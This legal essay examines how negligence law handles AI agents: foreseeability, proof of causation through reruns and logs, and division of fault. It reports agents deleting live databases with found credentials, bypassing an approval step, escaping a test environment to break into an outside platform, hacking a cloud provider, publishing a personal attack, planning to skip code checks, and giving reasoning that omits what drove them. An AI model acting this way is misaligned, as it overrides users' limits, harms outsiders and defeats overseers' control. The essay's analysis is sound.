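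Presuming intent raises a more serious objection. The law reserves its harshest consequences for people who meant to do wrong. These include wider damages, prison and, in some countries, punitive awards. When a hotel's agent invents a discount, the hotel has made a foreseeable kind of false statement, and guests will foreseeably rely on it. If that were enough to presume an intent to deceive, an ordinary hallucination would become fraud. The presumption would also face a constitutional obstacle in American defamation law, because a public official who sues must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

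Ramakrishnan's narrower test, which compares the agent with a human who behaved the same way, avoids part of this problem because it leaves out honest mistakes. But a judge must still imagine what that human was thinking. This is easy if the agent's written reasoning sets out a plan to mislead the customer, but much harder if the log contains only a false sentence, which either a liar or a mistaken employee could have written.

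## Whether the harm was foreseeable

A guest who sues a hotel for negligence has to show that a reasonable hotel would have anticipated the harm, but not that anyone intended it. A company whose agent has done something strange will naturally argue that nobody could have anticipated it. California's section 1714.46 stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but still lets them argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Whether that argument succeeds depends on what the company had to foresee: that something might go wrong, that this type of harm might follow, or that the agent would cause it in this particular way.

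### Harm, type and manner

IMDA's working group matches these questions to the stages of a negligence claim in Singapore. Whether some harm to the claimant was foreseeable helps decide if the defendant owed a duty of care. Whether the type of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss, was foreseeable limits the damages. The way the harm happened generally doesn't need to be foreseeable.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) is the usual authority on whether the manner of the harm must be foreseeable. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it, while they took a tea break. Two boys took a lamp inside to explore. The lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion, and the younger boy, who was eight, fell in and was severely burned. The House of Lords allowed his claim because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a lamp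 might get burned, even though the burns came from an unexpected explosion rather than from spilled paraffin.

The type of harm can be hard to separate from the manner in which it happens. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a lid into a vat of molten chemicals. The heat broke the lid down, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. Nobody had known that the lid could cause an eruption. A burn from the splash would have been foreseeable, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected the man's claim. The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, and deployers' lawyers will cite it whenever an agent does something new.

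American courts ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk, according to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), a study of how American negligence law should treat agents. Claimants have also lost because the chain of events was too unexpected or because they were outside the group of people at risk. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally dislodged a passenger's package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her.

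Courts need a limit on liability such as foreseeability because the consequences of an act never end. Owen (2009) argues that it makes little sense to call an action wrong if the person who took it could not have imagined that it might do harm.

Causing a foreseeable harm isn't always negligent. The cricket club in *Bolton v Stone* could foresee that a ball might hit someone in the street, but it won because the chance was so small. A small chance is a weaker excuse when the harm is easy to prevent. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), a ship's crew let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and damaged other ships. The Privy Council held that the ship's engineer should have recognised the slight risk of fire and prevented it, since there was no good reason to discharge the oil. In an earlier case about the same fire, the Privy Council had accepted on different evidence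 that the fire was unforeseeable. An agent's unlikely deletion of data is similar to the oil spill if the company could have prevented it by moving one password out of the agent's reach.

The test in contract is narrower and covers only losses that both sides could reasonably have had in mind when they made the agreement. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late for repair, and the mill stood idle. The owners couldn't recover their lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to know that they had no spare. If a hotel's agent wrongly cancels a room, the guest can expect to recover the extra cost of a similar room nearby. The guest usually couldn't recover the loss of a business deal that fell through because they arrived late, unless the hotel knew about the deal when it took the booking.

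### One failure at three levels

Lawyers on each side can make the same event sound foreseeable or unforeseeable by describing it more or less generally. The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 shows how:

- Broad: software with access to a company's systems damages its data.
- Intermediate: a coding agent finds a powerful credential and uses it to delete data that the company needs.
- Narrow: an agent whose login fails in a test copy finds a token meant for web domains in an unrelated file, guesses that deleting a storage volume will affect only the test copy, and wipes the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

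Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Nobody could deny having foreseen it in broad terms, though hardly anyone could have predicted the details. At an intermediate level of detail, it was foreseeable by then because Replit's agent had deleted a live database nine months earlier.

*Foreseeability Conventions*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, reports more than a century of complaints that judges can call almost any consequence foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how they describe the events. It quotes the remark in *Thing v. La Chusa*, a 1989 California judgment, that on clear days "a court can foresee forever". According to the article, the standard survives because of conventions, or settled ways of applying it in particular fields and situations. Courts have no such convention for agents yet, so the first few judgments could have a lasting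 influence.

Under the Third Restatement, the level of generality can be chosen less arbitrarily by asking what made the act careless. Suppose a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks someone's toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone, so the broken toe falls outside the risk. Leaving a powerful token where an agent can read it is careless because the agent might use it to do damage. That happened at PocketOS, so the strange way the agent came to do the damage should make little difference.

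The same method can help a deployer. Suppose a hotel carelessly lets its agent open guests' medical notes, and the agent spends so long reading them that it misses the deadline for a group booking. The hotel was careless about privacy, but the lost booking has nothing to do with privacy, so the group would need to show some other carelessness, such as failing to test whether the agent meets deadlines.

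### Judging by the category of harm

Herbosch uses this kind of reasoning to argue that negligence law can still apply when agents are unpredictable. A claimant needs to show only that the category of harm was foreseeable, and Herbosch thinks the categories are usually obvious, because current systems do specific jobs. A diagnostic tool may give a wrong diagnosis, and a self-driving car may crash. A deployer that relies on an agent knowingly takes a risk, and the court must decide whether that risk was reasonable. If the deployer can't supervise individual actions, the court should look at the deployer's decision to use the agent and keep using it.

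Requiring only that the category of harm be foreseeable works well for a hotel's booking agent, which may cancel the wrong room, refund the wrong guest or disclose somebody's details, but less well for an assistant that can use any website. Herbosch accepts that even the category of harm may become unpredictable as agents become more autonomous.

Weil reaches a similar position from a different starting point. As Abungu reports, Weil wants courts to hold AI developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. But in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil is chiefly concerned with disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims, and proposes punitive damages to make developers careful in advance. That reason for a broad test has little force against a hotel that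 misquotes its refund terms, because the hotel can pay for the mistake.

A category of harm can also be too broad to be useful. IMDA's group discussed a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. On one view, the company is liable because it could foresee that the agent would cause financial loss, at least through bad trades, and theft is just an unexpected way of causing it. But bad trades lose the money of the company or its clients, whereas theft takes money from strangers, and different precautions prevent each. "Financial loss" is therefore probably too broad to treat as one type of harm. A fairer description would be "an agent with access to accounts takes money it has no right to", which a reasonable company could also have foreseen.

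### When opacity is the defendant's own choice

Abungu argues that developers shouldn't be able to rely on unpredictability that they chose. They could build simpler models, such as decision trees, whose workings people can follow. They prefer large neural networks because these are more accurate and can do more, even though their results are harder to explain or predict. They also decide how much to leave to the agent. If those decisions make an injury harder to foresee, the injured person shouldn't bear the consequences.

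Some object that opacity is inherent in the technology. Abungu answers that it results from design decisions, but this is only partly convincing. No decision tree can read a guest's email and rearrange a week of bookings, so the real choice was whether to build an agent at all. Abungu has a better answer to the objection that the whole industry builds models this way, because courts have long held that an industry's custom can itself be careless.

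The proposed reform concerns duty, because that is where American judges can dismiss a case before a jury hears it. State courts differ widely on this point:

- Some, such as Oregon's, effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable.
- Others, including Iowa's and Nebraska's, presume a duty but may reject it for strong reasons of policy.
- New York's look closely at the facts of each case.

Abungu would change nothing in states like Oregon. Courts in states like Iowa would reject a duty only in extraordinary cases, such as those that raise serious national security concerns. Courts in states like New York would accept, as a general rule, that an agent may foreseeably injure people through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). Suppose a hospital's agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery and the patient dies. In a state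 where courts examine the details when deciding whether there was a duty, the developer might get the case dismissed by arguing that nobody could have predicted this scheduling error. Under Abungu's rule, the family's case would get past the question of duty, and a jury would decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the death was too remote.

Abungu wrote about developers and personal injury, and the argument only partly extends to deployers and financial loss. A deployer didn't choose the model's architecture and usually knows less about it. But its choice was freer than the developer's in one way, since a hotel can often use ordinary software instead or give the agent fewer permissions. IMDA's group likewise noted that an agent's autonomy may be a design choice by any of the companies involved. If a hotel could have used a fixed cancellation form but chose an agent because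 it was cheaper, the unpredictability of agents is a poor excuse.

The reform would add little to claims against deployers. The hospital already owes its patient a duty of care, and a hotel usually has a contract with its guest. The people who struggle to establish a duty are strangers who lose only money, and Abungu deliberately leaves them out. The proposal is limited because it covers only personal injury and because juries would still examine breach and remoteness. If it also covered financial loss, a developer could owe a duty to everyone who might lose money because of a false sentence. Abungu's reasons for the restriction also weigh against extending the proposal to such losses, since they rely on the special importance that tort law gives to people's bodies and minds.

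### What general foreseeability leaves open

Even if everybody could foresee a harm, a court must still decide who should have prevented it. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that general foreseeability helps to establish a duty, but argues that it can't divide fault among a user, a deployer and a developer.

One of Yao's examples, first reported by the New York Times in March 2026, shows the difficulty. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay that but eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. An agent that can negotiate may obviously promise too much, and Heyneman could foresee that as well as the companies that supplied the agent could.

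Yao would ask whether the harmful step followed from the user's goal, whether it was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent needed confirmation first. Confirmation should be compulsory for actions that are irreversible, affect outsiders, involve significant money or have legal consequences. Under this approach, the companies would probably bear much of the loss if their software let the agent commit to five-figure payments without asking. Heyneman would bear more of it if he had knowingly given the agent authority to sign contracts. This sensible division also depends on foreseeability, because the sponsorship was the kind of step a supplier should have expected and blocked.

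Some members of IMDA's group went further than any of these writers. They suggested that because everyone knows agents behave in unexpected ways, anyone who builds or uses one might be taken to have foreseen and accepted the risk. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement gives this some support, since a company can hardly call an AI's unexpected behaviour unforeseeable if AI is unpredictable by definition. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, the statement defines AI as autonomous technology with unpredictable output, opaque reasoning and limited control by the user.

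The argument that an agent's harm is foreseeable because agents are known to act unexpectedly has no natural limit. Suppose a hotel tells its booking agent to free up some rooms, the agent emails guests a false bomb warning, and one of them breaks a leg on the stairs. Knowing that agents surprise people gave the hotel no reason to expect booking software to cause broken bones. If that general knowledge were enough, deployers would be liable for everything their agents did, which is in effect strict liability. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues for adopting no-fault schemes openly, on the ground that it is often impossible to trace an agent's act to a human source. The Singapore group also recognised that foreseeability would remain a problem unless courts tied it to a defined type of harm.

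A court can properly consider an agent's known unpredictability when deciding whether the deployer breached its duty. A deployer that can't predict everything its agent might do has good reason to take precautions that don't require such predictions, such as limiting the agent's access, keeping separate backups and capping spending. If it takes none of these precautions and the agent deletes customers' records, the deployer shouldn't escape liability just because the agent deleted them in a new way.

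### How notice builds up

Courts judge foreseeability by what people knew, or should have known, at the time. *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two men who were paralysed by a spinal anaesthetic in 1947, after disinfectant seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. A textbook first alerted doctors to this danger in 1951. The English Court of Appeal held that the hospital had not been negligent, and Lord Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital would be negligent if it ignored the danger once the warning had been published. Deployers of language-model agents are in the same position, but new warnings about agents are published every few weeks.

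Research such as the Berkeley taxonomy shows that agents fail to ask for clarification and act against their own reasoning. A small hotel can argue that it could not have foreseen these failures because nobody expects hoteliers to read machine-learning papers. That argument would be weaker for a software company, or for a hotel whose supplier had summarised the findings in its manual.

Warnings from developers are therefore more useful to a claimant if they are specific. IMDA's group suggests that developers disclose weaknesses such as gaps in how reliably a model follows instructions and asks for human confirmation. A deployer that reads "the agent may continue without approval if nobody responds" knows what to test, but one that reads "the agent may sometimes take unexpected actions" learns only that the agent is fallible.

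Earlier incidents are stronger evidence that a harm was foreseeable when they resemble the new one. The group heard about an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software. The head of engineering had to approve the change before it went live, but was off work in another time zone. The agent recognised the restriction and found a way around it. Anyone who knows of this incident can foresee that an agent may bypass an approval step when the approver is unavailable. A deployer's own logs are even stronger evidence, because they show what that deployer knew rather than what it might have read.

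A much more serious incident came to light in July 2026. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, OpenAI reportedly disclosed that an agent, without direct human instruction, had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The bug-fixing agent was doing ordinary work when it got around a restriction instead of stopping. A hotel would find that case harder to dismiss than the escape from a test environment, which it could fairly argue has little bearing on a booking assistant. A deployer that now gives an agent an unrestricted browser should expect a court to ask what would have stopped the agent when it met an obstacle.

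The taskforce's final statement says that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain, Legal IT Insider reports. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the statement also says that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes while acting autonomously. Each public disclosure of a risk makes it harder for a developer to call similar harm unforeseeable, but deployers who read it also learn of the risk.

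### Invented citations

Lawyers who cite invented cases have tested the defence of ignorance more thoroughly than anyone else. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a brief filed in a New York federal court cited six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a federal judge in Colorado identified nearly thirty defective citations in one brief, including invented cases and misquotations. Restrepo and colleagues describe similar incidents in Australia and Canada. They also describe *Fletcher v. Experian*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision that confirms how far existing duties cover the problem.

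Many of the first lawyers to face sanctions said they hadn't known AI could invent a case, or had assumed it worked like a legal database. That excuse was believable in early 2023. Since 2024, the American Bar Association and authorities in Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina have told lawyers to understand the limits of generative AI before using it for clients, and courts have largely stopped accepting the excuse. One federal court district in Texas now requires lawyers who use generative AI to prepare a brief to disclose this on the first page.

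Repeated incidents and official warnings are enough to show that a competent lawyer would check each citation. Courts don't need the simplified model that Restrepo and colleagues rely on when they argue that invented cases are foreseeable because they can calculate when fabrication begins.

Unlike damages for negligence, sanctions punish a breach of duties to the court, and a judge can impose them even if nobody has lost money. They also depend on how the lawyer behaved. The judge in *Mata* sanctioned the lawyers largely because they kept defending the invented cases after the court had questioned them, whereas the judge in *United States v. Cohen* imposed no sanctions because there was no proof of bad faith. A client who sues for malpractice must show that the invented citation caused a loss, such as the dismissal of a claim that would otherwise have succeeded.

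The sanctions cases still matter to other deployers because they show what a deployer can be expected to know. If a lawyer in 2026 can't say that invented cases came as a surprise, a hotel will struggle to say the same of an invented refund policy, particularly after the publicity around *Moffatt*. The hotel would do better to argue that it took reasonable precautions against a known risk.

### The midnight class booking

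These arguments are harder to apply to IMDA's invented case. Alice had told her assistant, supplied by Y, to ask before any sensitive step, but while she was asleep it hacked into the cloud provider Z to book her a class. Suppose again that a concierge firm has licensed the agent from Y and offers it to members such as Alice.

The group mainly doubted whether Z and the people whose data leaked were close enough to the companies behind the agent to be owed a duty. Some members thought that control could make up for this, since a company that decides how an agent works should have its potential victims in mind. That argument is stronger for Z, because if the firm invites its members to link their cloud storage, the providers of that storage are a limited set of companies whose systems its agents use every day. The people whose files happened to be on the same servers could be anyone. Z and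 these people would also have to overcome the rule against recovering purely financial losses.

On breach, the group considered what each party controlled:

| Party | What reasonable care might have required | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose what it still gets wrong | It can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model |
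| Tool provider | Block websites known to be harmful | Its tool worked correctly |
| System provider, Y | Test whether the agent obeys instructions and takes illegal steps; give users a way to supervise it | How much testing is enough for an agent that can do almost anything |
| User, Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, as she did | Watching it all night would defeat its purpose |
| Cloud provider, Z | Take the industry's usual security measures, as it did | Whether it should also guard against agents in particular |

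The group proposed judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user", and by that standard she seems to have done enough. Y warned in its terms that the agent might act unexpectedly, and made users responsible for what it did. Those terms may affect Alice's rights against Y, but Z never agreed to them.

The concierge firm is more exposed to liability than Alice because it could have foreseen the situation, even if it could not have foreseen the hack. Popular classes open at midnight, members sleep, and websites go down, so it is ordinary for an agent to need approval and be unable to get it. The firm should have tested what its agent does then. If it relied on a written instruction to ask first, and had no software that stopped the agent when nobody answered, a court could well find it careless. It could also have limited the browser to the sites needed for a booking, although that would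 have made the agent less useful.

On remoteness, some of the group thought that breaking into a company's servers was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation for a personal assistant. This is the *Doughty* view, which treats the hack as a new kind of accident. On the *Hughes* view, the firm could foresee that an agent might get around a restriction and access data without permission, and the hack was merely a dramatic way of doing so.

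Which view prevails may depend on the date. When the group published its paper in May 2026, a firm could plausibly have argued that booking assistants don't hack cloud providers. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, a court would find it easier to treat unauthorised access as a foreseeable type of harm from an agent with a browser and a deadline. The court might still distinguish Z's downtime, which follows directly from the break-in, from the identity thefts, which also required criminals to find and misuse the leaked data.

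### Which failures a deployer can still call unforeseeable

The table ranks failures from most to least foreseeable as of the end of 2026. A deployer's own experience can move a failure up the list. For example, the Singapore case would rank near the top if there had been one earlier hack by the same agent.

| Failure | Could the deployer call it unforeseeable? | Its better argument |
|---|---|---|
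| Hallucination, including confident errors | Almost never, after the sanctions cases and *Moffatt* | It tested the agent and supplied correct information |
| Breaking a limit that nobody stated | Hardly ever; agents in *AM-Bench* did so in about 95% of runs | No reasonable business would have thought to state that limit |
| Guessing instead of asking | Hardly ever; studies have measured it repeatedly | The mistake was too cheap to justify an interruption |
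| Obeying commands hidden in an email or web page | Rarely; security researchers have described the attack for years | The attack was new and the usual defences were in place |
| Deleting data with a credential that it happened to find | Rarely, since the Replit and PocketOS deletions | A supplier misdescribed what the credential could do |
| Over-literal reading | Sometimes; the tendency is well known, but the harm depends on facts the deployer may not have had | The instruction would have seemed clear to a careful employee |
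| Bypassing an approval step or a stated limit | Sometimes; agents usually obey stated limits, but published exceptions are accumulating | It enforced the limit in software and the agent defeated it |
| Breaking into an outsider's systems during ordinary work | Plausibly before July 2026, less so since | The agent had no tools that seemed capable of it |
| A type of harm unrelated to the agent's job, such as the broken leg | Usually | The harm was outside any risk that made its conduct careless |

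## Proving the cause and dividing the loss

A deployer who was careless about an obvious risk may still owe nothing, because the claimant must also prove that the carelessness caused the loss. Under the usual test, the claimant must show that the harm probably would not have happened but for the breach. The agent's mistake is often easy to find in the log, but it is harder to show that proper care by some person or company would have prevented it.

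Causation is easier to prove for some missing precautions than for others. If PocketOS had kept its token out of the agent's reach, the agent could not have used it to delete the database. A claim based on a missing approval step is weaker. Suppose a company's agent sends a client's money to the wrong account, and the client complains that nobody reviewed the payment. If the company's reviewers would have caught only 46% of such errors, a review would probably have missed this one. The company may have been careless to leave out a review that would have saved more than it cost, but the client hasn't proved that the omission caused the loss.

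### When the same prompt gives different results

An agent may handle the same request differently each time, because the model's output is partly random and because websites and databases change. Nobody can be certain what it would have done with better instructions. But a civil court requires only a probability above 50%, and an expert can estimate the probability by experiment.

Suppose a hotel forgot to tell its agent that wedding parties pay by invoice, and the agent cancelled a wedding. An expert runs the job 100 times with the hotel's instructions and 100 times with the missing sentence added. The agent cancels the wedding 40 times in the first set and 10 times in the second. The share of cancellations that the omission explains is

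(40 − 10) / 40 = 75%

so the omission probably caused this one. (The true figure could be higher, because the extra sentence might prevent some cancellations and provoke others, and the totals would hide this.) If the agent had cancelled 25 weddings in the second set, the figure would be 37.5%, and the couple would probably lose on this evidence. English courts don't normally award 37.5% of the loss instead. The test result supports the couple only if the careless version causes the harm more than twice as often as the careful one.

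More runs make the estimate of risk more precise. If the careless version makes 40 cancellations in 100 runs and the careful version makes 10 in 100, the careless version is four times as risky, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1 to 7.5. If the counts are 8 and 2 in 20 runs each, the ratio is the same but the interval is about 1 to 17, so the omission might have made no difference. Courts don't demand 95% confidence, but a judge would have good reason to give the smaller test little weight.

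The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects evidence of this kind. A&O Shearman says the taskforce thinks the but-for test will often remain workable, and that experts could help to prove cause with simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. Such simulations partly address the worry that nobody can see inside a model. Some members of IMDA's group thought it close to impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what had gone wrong, since the cause might be the quantity or labelling of the training data. The couple only have to show that one more sentence would probably have saved the wedding. They can do that without finding the fault in the model, much as a drug trial can show that a medicine works before anyone knows how.

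### Rerunning the failed job

The expert can restore the moment before the mistake and change one thing. This is better than starting the whole job again, because the agent may then never reach the situation in which it failed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this method on 62 failed jobs in a simulated online shop, where agents issued refunds, handled recalls and corrected stock records. They restored the shop to its exact state before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with another and let the same agent continue from there in five separate runs. They also ran five "placebo" continuations with the original action, so that they did not credit the new action with successes the agent would have had anyway.

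Thirteen AI models read the records of the failed jobs and proposed replacement actions. The top scorer, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but its lead over the other models was not statistically reliable. Five of the jobs could not be repaired by any of the models. An AI system can therefore suggest where to look, but an expert witness should test its suggestion before repeating it in court. Canale and Soulis also cite a finding that, on existing benchmarks, blaming the last step matches the official answer 67% to 96% of the time, so a high score on such a benchmark may give a witness little reason to trust a tool.

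An action that repairs a run isn't necessarily the original cause of the failure, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. Suppose the hotel's agent misreads the invoice note at step 5 and cancels the wedding at step 40. Correcting either step would save the wedding, so both are causes, but the court can't tell from either whether the hotel was at fault. To test that, the expert has to change something the hotel controlled, such as the instruction or the agent's permission to cancel.

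*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles randomness similarly, by having the agent redo one choice many times and measuring how much the outcomes shift. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples with known causes, so an opposing lawyer could easily challenge it.

Restoring the right moment is also easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated test in which tools failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original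 run. An expert who compared the reruns only with each other would have missed the error.

A fixed program chose the actions in that experiment and the final result was always the same, so the experiment doesn't show that such a gap would change a verdict about a real agent. But it does give lawyers good reason to ask an expert whether an unaltered rerun reproduced what happened. If the model runs on its developer's servers, exact repetition may be impossible, and in that case the expert will have to compare how often each outcome occurs.

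Pakhomov and Nijkamp mainly object to naming the cause of a failure from a transcript alone. Poor checking, for example, is common in successful runs as well as failed ones, so finding it in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure. They cite an experiment that presented identical false claims to models either as the model's own thoughts or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Changing the apparent source shifted the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points, an effect no one could have found by reading a single log.

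Both sides should also do their reruns early, because developers retire old models. A claimant who sues three years later may find that the model in question is no longer available.

### What to keep in the log

The value of a rerun depends on the record it starts from. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools. It sorts the causes of an incident into design, circumstances and errors in the agent's processing. In one example, a customer-service agent normally looks up a customer's order history, but sometimes gives generic advice because a limit on requests blocks the search. An investigator who had only the conversation log might conclude that the model hadn't tried the search, but one who also had the tool's replies could trace the failure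 to the limit and to whoever set it.

| What to record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Instructions from the user, deployer and system provider, with the date of each change | Whether somebody left out or misstated a limit |
| Versions and settings of the model and the surrounding software | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour, and what an expert has to rerun |
| Everything the model received, including documents, tool results and any shortened history | Whether the agent had the fact that it got wrong |
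| Each tool call, with its exact details and result | What the agent did, whatever it later reported |
| Permissions in force at the time | Who let the agent reach the data |
| Approvals: who gave them, when, and what the screen displayed | Whether the approver could have spotted the error |
| State of the affected data before the action | Whether a rerun starts from the right place |

Even complete records may not explain a model's behaviour. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the records, but could say only that several changes that each looked good on their own might have combined badly.

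Deployers must also decide how long to keep logs, which may contain a lot of customers' personal data. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. A claimant in England usually has six years to sue for breach of contract or for negligence that caused financial loss or property damage. A hotel that deletes all its logs after six months may therefore lack the evidence to defend itself, so it makes sense to keep them much longer for any job that led to a complaint.

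A company that fails to keep proper records can weaken its own position in court. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a sailor's widow sued over his deafness, and the shipping company that had employed him had failed to measure noise levels. The English Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence benevolently when the defendant's breach had made proof difficult. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce would let courts do the same when a company fails to record or keep information about an AI system.

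American federal courts are less generous about lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. The rule also covers only records that once existed, so it does little against a company that never logged its agent's tool calls. Yao would go further and treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, which could shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. That would remove the incentive to record as little as possible.

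### Written reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and lawyers will want to treat it as a record of why the agent acted. IMDA's group noted that this might help Alice, whose assistant wrote that it was hacking the cloud provider without asking because she was asleep and the class might fill up. If the agent interpreted her instructions as requiring it to ask and went ahead anyway, clearer wording would probably have made no difference, so any weakness in her wording didn't cause the hack.

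That argument works only if the text reflects what drove the action, and experiments show that it sometimes doesn't. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When a model had evidently used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old, and they could answer the questions without much working. METR found later that year that written reasoning was much more informative when a task was too hard for the model to do without it.

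Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed its plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. The same research found that penalising a model for writing such thoughts may teach it to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. A court would therefore want to know how the developer had trained the model, as well as what the model wrote.

Judges should be more cautious about drawing conclusions from what the agent's reasoning omits than from what it includes. If the agent wrote "Alice is asleep", it had almost certainly processed that fact, but the price of the class may have influenced it even if it never mentioned the price. An expert can also test the stated reason by rerunning the agent with Alice awake and plenty of places in the class. If the agent still hacks the server in most of those reruns, her being asleep was not the reason.

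An agent's later explanation of its actions is weaker evidence. When Crane asked the model why it had deleted the PocketOS database, it generated a new answer from the record available to it, and a leading question might have produced a different one. Some developers show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, so a claimant may need a court order to get the original.

### Finding where the agent left its task

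A court can also use Yao's questions about the Davos sponsorship to read a log without settling what the model was thinking. The court checks that a human set a goal, then looks for a chain of stated sub-goals or tool calls connecting that goal to the harmful step. It also checks what the agent was permitted to do and whether the agent should have asked first.

If the agent used an unauthorised means to reach the user's own goal, as in the Davos sponsorship deal, Yao would ask who controlled the means. If the agent replaced the goal with a different one, which Yao calls "autonomous drift", Yao would hold the developer liable instead of the user.

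In one of Yao's cases, a software maintainer named Shambaugh reported in February 2026 that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after its code was rejected. The person running the agent had reportedly told it to find bugs, submit fixes, answer comments and blog, and had not read the post. The agent had permission to blog, but it should have asked before publishing this post because the post could damage a stranger's reputation.

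It is harder to say whether the attack served the goal. Yao thinks that the agent drifted when it turned criticism of its code into an attack, since neither instructions nor checked facts supported the change. But if the log contains the sentence "Public pressure may persuade the maintainer to accept the fix", the attack looks like a nasty means to the original goal. If it instead contains "The maintainer treated me unfairly and people should know", the agent seems to have acquired a new goal. One sentence of generated text could therefore change the division of liability for the same post, even though it may not reflect what drove the agent.

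Yao still divides the blame sensibly. The person running the agent bears more of it if they knowingly gave the agent wide discretion or ignored warnings, and the supplier bears more if its software let an agent publish claims about people without review. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the proposed method against court decisions. The method shows where the agent departed from its task but not whether a precaution would have stopped it, so the parties may still need to rerun the agent with the precaution in place.

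### When several companies contributed

The but-for test can fail when several parties are at fault and no single breach was enough to cause the harm. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI. Each negligently releases the same amount of waste into a river, and only the combined amount is enough to cause harm. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce sees no reason in principle why a court could not hold each party liable for a "material contribution" to the damage. The same reasoning would cover two companies whose agents each send a tolerable number of requests to a hotel's server and together crash it.

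It wouldn't help a claimant who knows that one of three components failed but can't tell which. The nearest English precedent is *Fairchild* (2002), in which workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Scientists couldn't determine whose asbestos was responsible, so the House of Lords allowed the workers to recover from any employer that had materially increased the risk. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the taskforce's statement, told the Law Gazette that such claims are a reason to think the gap in proof for AI is more theoretical than real. That is optimistic for most victims of agents, because English courts have not applied the *Fairchild* rule outside personal injury.

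### Dividing a €100,000 loss

Once the court knows who caused the harm, it can divide the loss. If the claimant was partly to blame, English judges reduce the damages for contributory negligence. Mishcon de Reya report the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists. A&O Shearman add that the defence is more likely to succeed against a business that ignored the supplier's warnings or failed to step in when errors first appeared.

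Most American states use a similar system called comparative fault, although many award nothing to a claimant who bears more than half of the blame, and some award nothing even at exactly half. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, still generally deny damages to a claimant who was at all careless.

Suppose a baker keeps frozen stock worth €100,000 with a cold-storage firm and manages it through the firm's agent. The baker asks the agent to shut down an empty freezer, and it shuts down the full one. A court might find that:

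- the firm, as deployer, let the agent cut the power without approval (50% of the blame)
- the system provider supplied software that didn't check whether a freezer was empty (30%)
- the baker, as user, ignored a temperature alarm for six hours (20%).

Judges set these percentages without a formula, weighing how serious each fault was and how much it contributed to the damage. A log showing that the alarm reached the baker's phone, or that the provider had advised the firm to switch on approvals, could change them considerably.

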